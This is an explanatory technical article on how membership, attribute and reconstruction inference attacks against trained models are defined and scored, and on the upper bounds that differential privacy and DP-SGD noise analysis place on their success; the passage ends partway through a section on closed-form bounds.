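# Upper bounds on membership and attribute inference attacks against trained models, and what they explain about privacy

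## Privacy attacks on trained models and how their success is scored

A machine-learning model contains many numbers, called weights, which a training algorithm adjusts until the model performs well on a collection of example records. These records often contain information about people, such as hospital stays, purchases or photographs. A privacy attack on a trained model tries to infer information about those records from the model. Researchers carried out similar attacks on genomic data in the late 2000s, and Shokri and colleagues applied them to machine learning in 2017 (Jayaraman, Wang and colleagues, 2020, *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions*).

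An attacker may want to learn whether a person's record was in the training set (membership inference), the value of a hidden field in that record (attribute inference), or the whole record (reconstruction). Membership alone reveals a person's diagnosis if everyone in the training set was a patient with the same infection.

An upper bound on a privacy attack is a proven limit on how often any attacker of a specified kind can succeed. To interpret that limit, readers need to know what game the attacker is playing and what counts as a win.

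### The membership game

Researchers took from cryptography the habit of writing an attack down as a game between a challenger, who trains the model, and an attacker, who guesses. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, gave the membership game its usual form. Salem, Cherubin and colleagues (2022), in *SoK*, a survey of such games, restate it in an equivalent way that is easier to follow:

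1. The challenger draws all but one of the training records at random from a population.
2. The challenger draws two more records from the same population, a target and a substitute, and flips a fair coin.
3. On heads the target joins the training set. On tails the substitute takes its place.
4. The challenger trains the model.
5. The attacker receives the model and the target record, knows the population and the training algorithm, and guesses "member" or "non-member".

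An attacker who never looks at the model will be right half the time, so anything better than half must come from the model. This holds only if the non-members are chosen carefully. Suppose one record makes up half of all draws from the population, so nearly every training set contains it. If the challenger picks non-members only from outside the training set, an attacker can do very well without the model by calling that record a member whenever it appears. Yeom and colleagues avoid this by drawing non-members from the whole population, and accept that a "non-member" will sometimes be in the training set by chance.

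The measured risk also depends on who picks the target. Drawing the target at random measures the risk to an average person, and Salem and colleagues point out that the risk to an outlier can be much higher. In the harshest version, the attacker chooses both candidate records and the rest of the training set, and only has to identify which candidate the challenger used. Differential privacy is based on this worst case.

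The game does not specify how the attacker guesses. An attack rule is a fixed procedure for guessing. The simplest uses the model's loss on the target record, the penalty that training is meant to reduce. Training lowers the loss especially on members, so the attacker answers "member" when the loss is below a threshold. Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced a stronger rule, the Likelihood Ratio Attack (LiRA), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. The attacker trains many imitation models, some with the target record and some without, and checks which group's losses on that record are more like the real model's loss.

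### Guessing a field or a whole record

In the attribute inference game, the attacker gets the target record with one field missing, such as a patient's genotype, and has to fill it in. But people routinely fill in missing fields without access to the trained model, which survey statisticians call imputation. If nearly everyone with a certain diagnosis is over sixty, guessing that a patient with that diagnosis is over sixty is not an attack on the training data.

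There are two ways to allow for this. Yeom and colleagues mainly use the first, which runs the same attacker on people in the training set and on people outside it, and takes the difference in success. This cancels out whatever the attacker learned from the model about the population in general. The second compares the attacker with the best guesser who has no access to the model, so it includes general patterns that the attacker learned from the model. A patient may not care much about the distinction if the guess is right, but staying out of the data would have prevented only the leak that the first method measures.

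In the reconstruction game, the attacker tries to recover an entire training record. Balle, Cherubin and Hayes (2022) define a version in *Reconstructing Training Data with Informed Adversaries* in which the attacker has the finished weights, the training algorithm and every training record except one, and produces a candidate for the missing record. An error function measures how far the candidate is from the true record, and the attacker wins if the error is below a threshold. Choosing the function and the threshold is as much a policy question as a technical one. For example, a reconstructed photograph with a smudged background may still be a serious breach if the car's number plate is legible.

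The games overlap. Reconstruction becomes attribute inference when the attacker already knows most of the missing record. An attacker who can reconstruct a record accurately enough can also tell which of two candidates the challenger used, by picking the one closer to the reconstruction.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose the membership game runs for 2,000 rounds, 1,000 with a member as the target and 1,000 with a non-member. The attacker answers "member" for 300 of the members and 100 of the non-members.

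| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate (members correctly called members) | 300 / 1,000 | 30% |
| False positive rate (non-members wrongly called members) | 100 / 1,000 | 10% |
| Advantage (true minus false positive rate) | 0.30 − 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Precision ("member" verdicts that are right) | 300 / (300 + 100) | 75% |
| Success rate (all verdicts that are right) | (300 + 900) / 2,000 | 60% |
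| Prior success rate (right without seeing the model) | 1,000 / 2,000 | 50% |

Advantage runs from 0 for guessing to 1 for certainty. *Closed-Form Bounds for DP-SGD against Record-level Inference* (Cherubin, Köpf and colleagues, 2024) uses a general form that also works for attributes and for unequal odds. It divides the attacker's gain over the prior success rate by the largest possible gain, which is one minus the prior success rate. Here that is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50, or 0.20 again.

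Precision is the awkward one, because it depends on how many non-members the attacker has to sift through. In real life members are usually scarce. Jayaraman and colleagues write it as

precision = TPR / (TPR + γ · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true and false positive rates and γ is the number of non-members for each member. Keep the attacker in the table exactly as good as before but put 10,000 non-members in the pool, and there are 1,000 false alarms against 300 correct verdicts. Precision drops from 75% to 23%. With 100,000 non-members it is under 3%, and the advantage is still 0.20. In the example Jayaraman and colleagues give, also with 100 non-members to each member, advantage can be as high as 0.98 while precision sits near one half.

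In *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions*, Jebreel, Sánchez and colleagues (2026) reran LiRA on models trained with the usual precautions against overfitting (doing much better on training data than on new data). Their attacker had 256 imitation models but could not tune the threshold on the real model. When members made up 10% of the candidates or fewer, precision often fell substantially from near-perfect levels. A score from a balanced pool can therefore overstate what an attacker would learn in practice.

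Averages can also mislead in the other direction. Carlini and colleagues compare two hypothetical attackers with the same average success rate. One identifies a known 0.1% of users perfectly and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Only the first is dangerous. They then ran the loss rule on an image classifier and found that it was right 60% of the time overall. Among the 1% of images with the lowest loss, which the rule ranks as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than chance. It was more reliable at identifying non-members, and was always right for the 1% of images with the highest loss. They therefore recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, where the loss rule scores 0%.

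Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. The trade-off curve shows the lowest false negative rate (the share of members missed) that any attacker can reach at each false positive rate. For pure guessing, the two error rates add up to one. The further the curve falls below that line, the better the best possible attacker can distinguish members from non-members.

The prior success rate is hard to set for attribute inference because it depends on what the attacker already knew. Jayaraman and Evans (2022), in *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, tried to infer race in a set of US census records. Always guessing the most common value was right 78% of the time. Imputing race from the other fields, without access to the trained model, was right 82% of the time, and the best attack that queried the model was right 83% of the time. That attack has an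 advantage of about 0.23 with 78% as the prior success rate, but only about 0.06 with 82%. The second figure seems fairer for an attacker who knows the population well.

An attacker gains much more from a model when they know little about the population. Using a set of Texas hospital records, Jayaraman and Evans measured each attacker's precision on the 100 patients that attacker considered most likely to be Hispanic. With 50 sample records to learn from, imputation reached 24% and an attack that inspected the model's internals reached 50%. With 5,000 sample records, they reached 62% and 64%.

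### Differential privacy

Most of the upper bounds in this field rest on differential privacy (DP), a property of the training procedure and not of any single model that comes out of it. Take two data sets D and D′ that differ in one record, and write M for the randomised procedure. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set O of possible outcomes,

Pr(M(D) ∈ O) ≤ e^ε · Pr(M(D′) ∈ O) + δ

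Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, one record can raise the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^ε, plus δ. This factor is about 1.1 at ε = 0.1, 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and about 22,000 at ε = 10, so values of ε that look close together can give guarantees of very different strength. The δ term allows for a small probability that the e^ε bound fails. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) advises keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

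"Differ in one record" can mean either that one data set has an extra record or that one record replaces another. A replacement amounts to one removal and one addition, so a guarantee for replacement is typically twice as strong as one with the same ε for adding and removing (Annamalai, Balle and colleagues, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing*, 2025). Comparing two values of ε therefore requires knowing which definition each one uses.

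Later proofs rely heavily on two further properties of the guarantee. It holds whatever else the attacker knows, and it still holds after any further computation on the output, provided that computation does not use the data again.

### One step of DP-SGD

Ordinary training computes, for a batch of records, the gradient (the direction in which to nudge the weights so that the loss falls), takes a small step that way, and repeats. A record with an unusual gradient can pull the weights a long way. DP-SGD, the standard private method, limits the pull and then hides it. One step goes as follows in the version of Abadi and colleagues:

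1. Sample. Each of the N records enters the batch independently with probability q = L/N, so the batch holds L records on average.
2. Cap. The algorithm computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch and, if its length exceeds a limit C, shrinks it to length C. That is, g becomes g · min(1, C/‖g‖). With C = 1, a gradient of length 5 shrinks to a fifth of its size and one of length 0.4 stays as it is.
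3. Add noise. The algorithm sums the capped gradients, adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σC to every coordinate, and divides by L.
4. Update. It moves the weights against this noisy average, by an amount that the learning rate sets.

*How to DP-fy ML* (2023) stresses that the cap must be applied before averaging, because capping the average would still let a single record dominate it. After capping, no record can shift the sum by more than C. The noise is proportional to C, so σ alone determines how well the noise in one step hides one record's contribution. The update causes no further privacy loss because it only processes a quantity that is already private, as *Adversary Instantiation* (2021) explains. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) still gives the same capping and noise formulas.

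A full training run takes thousands of steps, and each one adds to the privacy loss. Privacy accounting calculates the total loss from σ, q and the number of steps, and returns ε for a chosen δ. *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023) points out that the usual accounting covers the release of every intermediate model as well as the final one. Most real attackers see only the final model, but tighter bounds for that setting are difficult to prove, and Cherubin and colleagues report that they tried and failed.

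### What a bound may fix or leave free

*Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) sorts privacy attacks by how the data set and target arise, what the attacker knows, sees and wants, and how an evaluator scores the result. When reading a theorem, it helps to add the attack rule to this list and to check five things, since a limit that holds for one choice may fail for another.

1. The attack rule. The theorem may cover a single procedure, such as thresholding the loss, or every procedure anyone could run.
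2. The attack goal: membership, an attribute or a whole record.
3. The attacker's knowledge. When Israel's Ministry of Health released synthetic records based on about 166,000 births, Cummings and colleagues considered a health organisation with full files on its own patients, a baby-shop chain that could work out birth dates but not birth weights, and a curious neighbour with no records at all. The worst-case attacker of differential privacy knows more than any of them. A less-informed attacker knows part of the data, or only the population.
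4. What the attacker sees: the model's outputs, its final weights, or every intermediate model. The usual labels are treacherous here. Salem and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who has the final weights, Cummings and colleagues for one who sees the gradients during training.
5. The data set or record. The limit may hold for every data set and every person in it, or only on average over random draws.

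Choices like these make up the threat model. An upper bound is a proven limit on how well any attacker within that model can do, including attackers nobody has thought of yet. An attack gives a lower bound. If an attack reaches an advantage of 0.20 against a training procedure, then, sampling error aside, no valid upper bound for that threat model can be below 0.20, though a better attack may exceed it. Audits are experiments that turn such results into a proven minimum for the leakage.

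An upper bound can be far above the true leakage because the proof is crude. Abadi and colleagues analyzed a run of 10,000 steps with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The best general theorem available for adding up the steps gave ε ≈ 9.34, a factor of more than 11,000 in the definition above. Their own accounting gave ε ≈ 1.26 for the same run, a factor of about 3.5.

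## Limits on membership inference that follow from differential privacy alone

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of training. An attacker uses that outcome to guess whether the record was in the training data, so differential privacy also limits how often the guess can be right. The proofs take only a few lines of algebra and assume nothing about the model, the data or how the attacker guesses.

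### From the definition to error rates

Take the harshest version of the membership game, in which the attacker knows every training record except one. Data set D contains the target, and D′ has a substitute in its place. Under any attack rule, some finished models lead the attacker to say "member" and the rest lead to "non-member". Call the first group S. The true positive rate (TPR) is the chance that training on D produces a model in S, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the chance that training on D′ does. Putting S into the definition of (ε, δ)-differential privacy gives

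TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

At ε = 1 and a negligible δ, an attacker who mislabels 1% of non-members as members can correctly identify at most 2.7% of members. The same limit applies to attackers who randomize their guesses, because the randomness adds no information about the data.

The definition also holds with D and D′ exchanged, and for the models outside S. Together these give a second inequality, this time for correct "non-member" verdicts:

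1 − FPR ≤ e^ε · (1 − TPR) + δ

*Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy* (Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues, 2022) restates a theorem by Kairouz and colleagues that a procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if and only if both inequalities hold for every pair of neighbouring data sets and every possible S.

Most attackers know much less than this one. *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies* (Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues, 2020) extends the limit to the usual game, in which records are drawn at random, by supposing that the attacker also has the rest of the training set and both candidate records. Extra information cannot lower an attacker's best possible advantage, so a limit on the better-informed attacker also applies to the original one. The argument assumes that the records were drawn independently.

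### Three bounds on advantage

Advantage is TPR minus FPR. With δ = 0, subtracting FPR from both sides of the first inequality shows that advantage is at most (e^ε − 1) · FPR. Yeom and colleagues arrived at an expression of this kind, with the false negative rate in place of the FPR, and then used only the fact that an error rate cannot exceed 1. Their bound is

advantage ≤ e^ε − 1

This bound is loose because it allows for a false positive rate of 1, at which an attacker calls every non-member a member and has no advantage. Once ε exceeds ln 2 (about 0.69), the bound is above 1, the largest possible advantage, and rules nothing out.

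Erlingsson, Mironov and colleagues (2019), in *That which we call private*, rearranged the same inequality to show that FPR is at least e^−ε · (TPR − δ). Advantage is then at most (1 − e^−ε) · TPR + δe^−ε, and setting TPR to its largest value, 1, gives

advantage ≤ 1 − e^−ε + δe^−ε

This version allows a positive δ and never exceeds 1, but it is still not tight. To reach the bound at ε = 1, an attacker would have to identify every member while misclassifying only 37% of non-members. That is impossible under the second inequality, because an attacker who misses no members must have a false positive rate of at least 1 − δ.

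Humphries and colleagues removed the slack by using both inequalities together. Rearranged, they are

FPR + e^ε · (1 − TPR) ≥ 1 − δ

(1 − TPR) + e^ε · FPR ≥ 1 − δ

Adding them gives (1 + e^ε) · (1 − advantage) ≥ 2(1 − δ), and therefore

advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

For small ε this is roughly ε/2, half of what either earlier bound allows.

No smaller limit can follow from ε and δ alone, because a simple procedure reaches this one. The procedure publishes a single statement about whether the target is in the data. With probability δ, the statement is guaranteed to be true. Otherwise, it is true with probability e^ε / (1 + e^ε). This procedure satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy exactly, and an attacker who believes the statement has the advantage in the formula. Real training algorithms do not publish such statements, so the true limit for one of them may be lower, but proving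 this requires further facts about the algorithm, such as the shape of the noise it adds.

The table uses δ = 0 for the first bound and δ = 10⁻⁵ for the other two. The last column converts the tightest bound into a success rate in a game where half the targets are members.

| ε | Yeom and colleagues | Erlingsson and colleagues | Humphries and colleagues | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
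| 0.1 | 0.105 | 0.095 | 0.050 | 52.5% |
| 1 | 1.72 (no limit) | 0.632 | 0.462 | 73.1% |
| 4 | 53.6 (no limit) | 0.982 | 0.964 | 98.2% |
| 8 | 2,980 (no limit) | 0.9997 | 0.9993 | 99.97% |

At ε = 0.1, even the best attacker does little better than guessing. The tightest bound still limits the attacker somewhat at ε = 1 but hardly at all by ε = 4, although Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues describe ε of about 4 as a common choice in practice. The ε must also match the game. If the game swaps one record for another, a guarantee of ε = 1 for adding or removing a record counts as ε = 2, and the tightest bound rises from 0.46 to 0.76.

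The first inequality remains useful at somewhat larger values of ε than the bounds on advantage do, provided the attacker has to avoid false positives. At a false positive rate of 0.1% and ε = 4, an attacker can identify at most 5.5% of members, even though the bound on advantage is 0.96. At the same false positive rate, the inequality stops limiting the attacker at about ε = 6.9, where e^ε reaches 1,000 and the bound on the share of members identified reaches 100%.

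Choosing a small ε makes a model less accurate. Cherubin and colleagues observe that meaningful limits derived from (ε, δ) alone require so much noise that the model loses much of its usefulness. Erlingsson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Purchase-100, a standard set of shopping records, with and without noise, and compared the training accuracy. The private classifier reached 92% of the ordinary one's accuracy at ε = 100 and 71% at ε = 10, but neither setting gives a useful bound on advantage. At ε = 1, which does give a useful bound, it reached 14%.

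Cruder methods of adding up the privacy loss weaken the bound further. For the classifier with ε = 1, an older method gave ε = 12.3 and the crudest gave ε = 125. Either value raises the bound on advantage from 0.46 to almost 1.

### Precision when members are rare

Advantage does not account for how rare members are. *Bounding Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) bounds precision instead. It assumes that the training set is drawn from a finite pool of records, such as those of everyone who gave a company permission to use their data. Each record enters the training set independently, the target with probability p. The attacker may know the whole pool but not which records the company drew.

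In this setting there are (1 − p)/p non-members for each member, and that ratio takes the place of γ in the earlier formula for precision. With δ = 0, the false positive rate is at least e^−ε times the true positive rate, so

precision ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−ε · (1 − p)/p)

Thudi and colleagues prove this for the case where the other records are also random by pairing each possible training set that contains the target with the same set minus the target. Because records are included independently, the probabilities of the two sets are always in the ratio p to 1 − p. Differential privacy then limits how much the probability of any training outcome can differ between the two sets.

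The formula is easier to read as odds. Before seeing the model, the odds that the target is a member are p to 1 − p. A "member" verdict can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. At ε = 1 the calculation runs as follows:

- With p = 0.5, the odds rise from 1 to at most 2.72, so precision is at most 2.72 / 3.72, or 73%.
- With p = 0.1, the odds rise from 1/9 to at most 0.302, so precision is at most 0.302 / 1.302, or 23%.

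The first figure matches the best success rate in the table above. Thudi and colleagues cite an earlier bound, p + ε/4, which would give 75% and 35%.

A company with more data than it needs can lower p, the prior probability of membership, by training on a random subset. At ε = 2 and p = 0.01, an attacker's precision is at most 6.9%. Reducing ε alone cannot lower this limit below p, because even at ε = 0 an attacker who calls everyone a member has precision p.

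Thudi and colleagues tested the idea by running LiRA against models trained with DP-SGD on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). The sampling rate affected the attack's precision more than ε did. The attack's gain over calling every record a member was largest at intermediate sampling rates.

With the limit on precision fixed, a lower sampling rate allows a larger ε, and so less noise. They also tested whether the reduction in noise made up for the smaller training set. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to peak at a sampling rate of 30%, while on MNIST the best rate was often 50%. The later published version, *From Differential Privacy to Bounds on Membership Inference* (Thudi, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), adds a third image dataset and presents the bounds as a complement to differential privacy for cases where membership is the only concern.

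Some of the benefit of subsampling comes from lower starting odds, because each person is less likely to be in the data. At a given ε, the model can still multiply those odds by the same factor. With ε = 8, that factor is so large that an attacker's precision can reach 97% even when each person has only a 1% chance of being included (p = 0.01). The protection also disappears if the attacker finds out which records the company drew.

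### Attackers who rarely accuse anyone

The bound on precision requires δ = 0, but the usual analysis of DP-SGD gives δ > 0. Thudi and colleagues built a small example showing that this difference matters.

The pool has two records. The first is always in the training set, and the second is included with probability one half. The model is a logistic regression with a single weight, which starts at one million. The first record is chosen so that its gradient is practically zero. The second has a large gradient, which DP-SGD caps at length 1, so it moves the weight down by exactly 1. Training lasts one step, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 4.04, enough for ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵.

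The final weight therefore follows a bell curve centred on 1,000,000 if the second record is absent and on 999,999 if it is present. The attacker guesses "member" whenever the weight falls below a threshold. In the lower tail, the curve for "absent" shrinks faster than the curve for "present", so precision climbs towards 100% as the attacker lowers the threshold. No cap below 100% holds for every threshold, whereas ε = 1 with δ = 0 would have capped precision at 73%.

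However, such an attacker almost never makes a guess. Precision passes 73% only when the threshold is about 16 below the starting weight, and a training run that includes the second record ends that low about once in 10,000 times. To reach 92%, the threshold has to be about 40 below the starting weight, and in practice no run ends that low.

Thudi and colleagues repaired the bound by including how often the attacker accuses members. Written with the true positive rate, it becomes

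precision ≤ 1 / (1 + e^−ε · (1 − p)/p · (1 − δ/TPR))

as long as the denominator is positive. If the attacker catches 10% of members and δ is 10⁻⁵, the correction is negligible. If the attacker catches only a share δ of them, the last factor is zero and the bound is 1. Advantage does not have this problem, because an attacker who hardly ever accuses anyone has hardly any advantage, however reliable the accusations are.

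A small δ changes little for most people in a large data set, but it can severely affect a rare individual. For example, a procedure that ignores the data during training but publishes the entire training set with probability δ satisfies (0, δ)-differential privacy. An attacker who guesses membership only after the set is published, by checking who is in it, makes no errors.

### When records depend on one another

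Humphries and colleagues object instead that the random-draw game assumes members and non-members come independently from one population, when organisations often train on people who have something in common, such as patients of the same hospital.

They therefore define a game with several sources of data, such as the hospitals in a city. The challenger picks a source at random and draws the whole training set from it. A member comes from that training set, and a non-member comes from one of the other sources. The attacker knows what each source's data look like in general but not which source the challenger picked. Without the model, the attacker can only guess, as in the original game.

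Under this model, the earlier bounds can fail badly. In an extreme case, each source contains n copies of a single record, so switching sources changes all n records at once and the definition of differential privacy must be applied n times. The factor e^ε becomes e^(nε), which for 10,000 records and ε = 0.01 is e^100. More generally, for data sets that differ in k records, ε grows to kε and δ grows to k · e^((k−1)ε) · δ, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo (2024). With ten linked records, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵ become ε = 10 and δ = 0.81.

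Humphries and colleagues then measured the effect on real data, using small neural networks trained with differential privacy. They used standard attacks, including the loss-threshold attack, and gave the attacker no information about how the records were related.

In the most artificial experiment, they split a set of US census records into two clusters of similar people, trained on one and took the non-members from the other. The attacks' advantage was close to 1 for ε of 1 and above, although the bound for independent records is 0.46 at ε = 1. A data set on criminal reoffending gave similar results, with an almost perfect advantage at ε = 10.

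Milder dependence also changed how well the attack worked. The researchers varied the share of men in the training data, kept the non-members evenly split and deleted the gender field. A model trained with ε = 0.01 on women only was about as exposed as one trained with no privacy protection on a balanced set. When the training set was mostly men, the loss threshold did worse than guessing, because women's incomes in these data were easier to predict even for a model trained on men. Accuracy was nearly the same on members and on held-out data with the same bias, so a company checking its model on such data would have noticed little.

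The effect also appeared in data that nobody had split for the purpose:

- Training on heart patients from one of four hospitals, with the other three supplying the non-members, raised the attack's advantage well above its level on shuffled data.
- Training on a single Texas health region produced a smaller increase.
- Two research groups had prepared separate data sets from the 1994 US census. Using one for members and the other for non-members made the attacks considerably stronger, and differential privacy did little to prevent it.

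These experiments show that the attacker can be right far more often than the bounds suggest, but not that any person's own record revealed their membership. In the cluster experiment, the model did well on the kind of people it was trained on, and the attacker identified members by recognising that kind of person. Erlingsson and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which every training image starts with a black pixel and every test image with a white one. An attacker can then separate the two perfectly, however private the training was.

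Humphries and colleagues agree that their result does not show a flaw in differential privacy. The guarantee compares training with a person's record to training without it, while everyone else's records stay the same. Suppose a model makes it obvious which hospital's patients it was trained on. An attacker names one of those patients as a member and is right. If that patient had refused to take part, the attacker would have seen nearly the same model, named the patient anyway and been wrong. The attacker relied on what the other patients' records reveal, which differential privacy does not guarantee to hide.

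The differential privacy guarantee is reassuring for a patient deciding whether to share a record, because refusing would barely have changed what the attacker concluded. It is less reassuring for a hospital deciding whether to publish the model, because if membership reveals a diagnosis, correct guesses about who is a member harm patients whatever information the guesses are based on.

The bounds still apply to an attacker who knows every other record, even when the records are related. The challenger's coin decides only between two candidates, and everything else is fixed and already known to this attacker. An attacker who knows less can learn about the other records from the model and use them as clues to which candidate was chosen, so the bounds may not hold in that case.

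Subsampling partly solves the problem of related records. If an organisation flips a separate coin for each record in a pool to decide whether to train on it, then each record's inclusion is independent of the others, and the precision bound of Thudi and colleagues applies wherever the pool came from. The bound limits how precisely an attacker can tell which people in the pool the organisation used, but the attacker could still work out which hospital supplied the pool.

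### Every attack rule, but one goal

Under their assumptions, these limits on advantage hold for every attack rule, including LiRA and the loss threshold, and for attackers with unlimited computing power. *Why Does Differential Privacy with Large ε Defend Against Practical Membership Inference* (Lowy, Li and colleagues, 2024) points out that differential privacy is a worst-case guarantee, which holds for every possible data set and even if the attacker already knows every other person's record.

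The attacker's goal, however, is always to decide whether one particular record was in the training set. The limit can be much weaker for even a slightly different question about membership. Thudi and colleagues consider an attacker who asks whether anyone from a certain group is in the data. If the group has ten people, each included independently with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one is in the training set is 65% before the attacker sees the model. At ε = 1, their formula allows that chance to rise to 93%, while the chance for a single named person can rise from 10% to at most 23%.

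Attribute inference is linked to membership inference but needs its own analysis. Yeom and colleagues proved that any attack that infers hidden fields better for training records than for other records can be turned into a membership inference attack that does better than random guessing. Strong protection against membership inference therefore also limits this kind of attribute inference. They found no comparable result in the other direction, so a model that resists attribute inference may still reveal who was in its training data.

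## Limits on membership inference computed from the noise added in training

A limit derived from ε and δ alone has to hold for every procedure with those values. Proofs that also use the Gaussian noise in DP-SGD give much lower limits for the same training run.

### One pair of ε and δ out of many

Suppose that training releases a single number. The number follows a bell curve, and adding the target's record moves the centre of the curve by one standard deviation of the noise. Many pairs of ε and δ describe this release. For every ε there is a smallest δ that makes the definition hold, and for a shift of μ standard deviations it is

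δ = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ)

where Φ(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table takes μ = 1 and puts four of these pairs into the bound of Humphries and colleagues, (e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1).

| ε | Smallest δ | Resulting bound on advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.383 | 0.383 |
| 1 | 0.127 | 0.530 |
| 2 | 0.021 | 0.767 |
| 4.38 | 0.00001 | 0.975 |

All four rows describe the same noise. Developers usually report a pair with a tiny δ, like the one in the last row, which gives the loosest bound on advantage. The first row gives the exact bound on advantage, although its large δ makes it look like a very weak guarantee.

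Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, warn that a single (ε, δ) pair doesn't rule out highly accurate attacks, although a more careful analysis does for most practical mechanisms. They prefer that developers report μ, which determines all the pairs. *Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (2024) recommends that developers who want to keep advantage below a target calculate the noise directly from that target, because choosing ε first leads to more noise than necessary and a less accurate model.

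### The best possible advantage

Let D contain the target's record and D′ not, and let S again be the set of outcomes for which the attacker says "member". The best advantage over all attack rules is

max over S of [Pr(M(D) ∈ S) − Pr(M(D′) ∈ S)]

Statisticians call this quantity the total variation distance between the two distributions. The best attacker guesses "member" exactly when the outcome is more likely with the record than without it. For two bell curves one standard deviation apart, the best threshold is halfway between their centres. The attacker then correctly identifies 69.1% of members and mistakes 30.9% of non-members for members, which gives an advantage of 0.383.

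The calculation assumes two equally likely possibilities. Chatzikokolakis, Cherubin and colleagues (2020) prove in *Bayes Security* that this is the worst case. Even with many candidates, or with some more likely than others at the start, the general form of the attacker's advantage is never higher than it is when the two candidates that are easiest to tell apart are the only options and are equally likely.

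Computing the distance for a real training run is much harder, because the outcome is a list of perhaps millions of weights and each of thousands of steps depends on the ones before. *Optimal Membership Inference Bounds for Adaptive Composition of Sampled Gaussian Mechanisms* (Mahloujifar, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2022) first uses Pinsker's inequality, which limits total variation to √(KL/2). KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) is another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and existing privacy accounting tools can bound it. The resulting limit is tighter than the one converted from ε, but it still overstates the distance. In the one-standard-deviation example it is 0.5, and once KL exceeds 2 it is too high to be useful.

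### Replacing the training steps one by one

The main proof avoids the model's complexity by assuming that the attacker sees the noisy gradient sum from every step. The finished weights are a function of those sums, so a limit on this attacker also applies to one who sees only the finished model, though that attacker may do considerably worse. In units of the cap C, the target record can change each sum by at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. In the first case, every record takes part in every step.

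1. Take the last step. Given everything that happened earlier, its output follows a bell curve, and the target moves the centre of that curve by at most 1.
2. Replace the step with a draw from a fixed bell curve, centred at 0 if the target is absent and at 1 if it is present. Two bell curves of equal width are easiest to tell apart when their centres are as far apart as possible, so this swap can only help the attacker.
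3. The new draw does not depend on the earlier steps, so move it to the front.
4. Repeat with whichever training step now comes last, until only simple draws remain.

Before the last step, the earlier outputs have already made membership look more or less likely to the attacker. The second part of the proof therefore has to hold for every such change in the odds. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that it does using a weighted form of total variation, which multiplies one of the two curves by a constant.

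After T steps, the attacker holds T independent numbers, each with a possible shift of 1. Together they are exactly as informative as one number with a shift of √T, so

advantage ≤ 2Φ(√T / 2σ) − 1

A run of 100 steps with σ = 10 gives a total shift of one standard deviation, and so the ceiling of 0.383 again.

In ordinary DP-SGD, the target enters each batch with probability q. If the target is in the training set, each step's draw therefore comes from the curve centred at 1 with probability q and from the curve centred at 0 otherwise. Over T steps there are 2^T possible patterns of participation, and the distance has no simple formula, so Mahloujifar and colleagues estimate it by simulation. They draw many sets of T numbers, compute how much more likely each set is under one hypothesis than the other, and average the results. The computation grows in proportion to the number of steps and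 does not depend on the size of the model.

For an attacker who sees every step, no smaller upper bound could hold for all data sets. If the target's gradient always reaches the cap and points in the same direction, and all the other gradients are zero, the attacker receives the simple draws used in the proof.

For one DP-SGD setting with ε = 4, Mahloujifar and colleagues obtain an upper bound of about 0.36 on the attacker's advantage, compared with about 0.97 from the conversion from ε. In a game where half the targets are members, this lowers the bound on the attacker's success rate from over 98% to 68%. The training is unchanged, so the model's accuracy is unaffected.

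### Adding a record or replacing one

The ceiling of 0.36 applies to a game in which the challenger either includes the target or leaves it out. In the usual membership game, another record replaces the target when it is left out, and the two records may move the weights in opposite directions. Mahloujifar and colleagues advise doubling the ceiling for that game, which gives 0.72. If the doubled ceiling is above 1, it no longer limits anything.

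Doubling always gives a valid upper bound, but the bound can be higher than the best achievable advantage. In the one-standard-deviation example, a substitute with the opposite gradient puts the two centres two standard deviations apart. The best advantage is then 0.683, while doubling 0.383 gives 0.766.

The same change does more to loosen the bound converted from ε and δ. It doubles ε and multiplies δ by 1 + e^ε, according to *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022). For the run with ε = 4, the converted bound rises above 0.999.

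Mahloujifar and colleagues left open the exact ceiling for replacement with random batches. Lebeda, Regehr and colleagues (2024) proved in *Avoiding Pitfalls for Privacy Accounting of Subsampled Mechanisms under Composition* that, in the worst case, the target and the substitute have capped gradients in opposite directions and all other gradients are zero. Their result holds for every value of ε, including 0, and extends to many steps, so the same kind of simulation can now find the exact ceiling.

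### A formula instead of a simulation

Cherubin and colleagues analyze the replacement game and arrive at a formula short enough for a spreadsheet:

advantage ≤ erf(q√T / (√2 · σ)) + an error term of order √(qT) / σ

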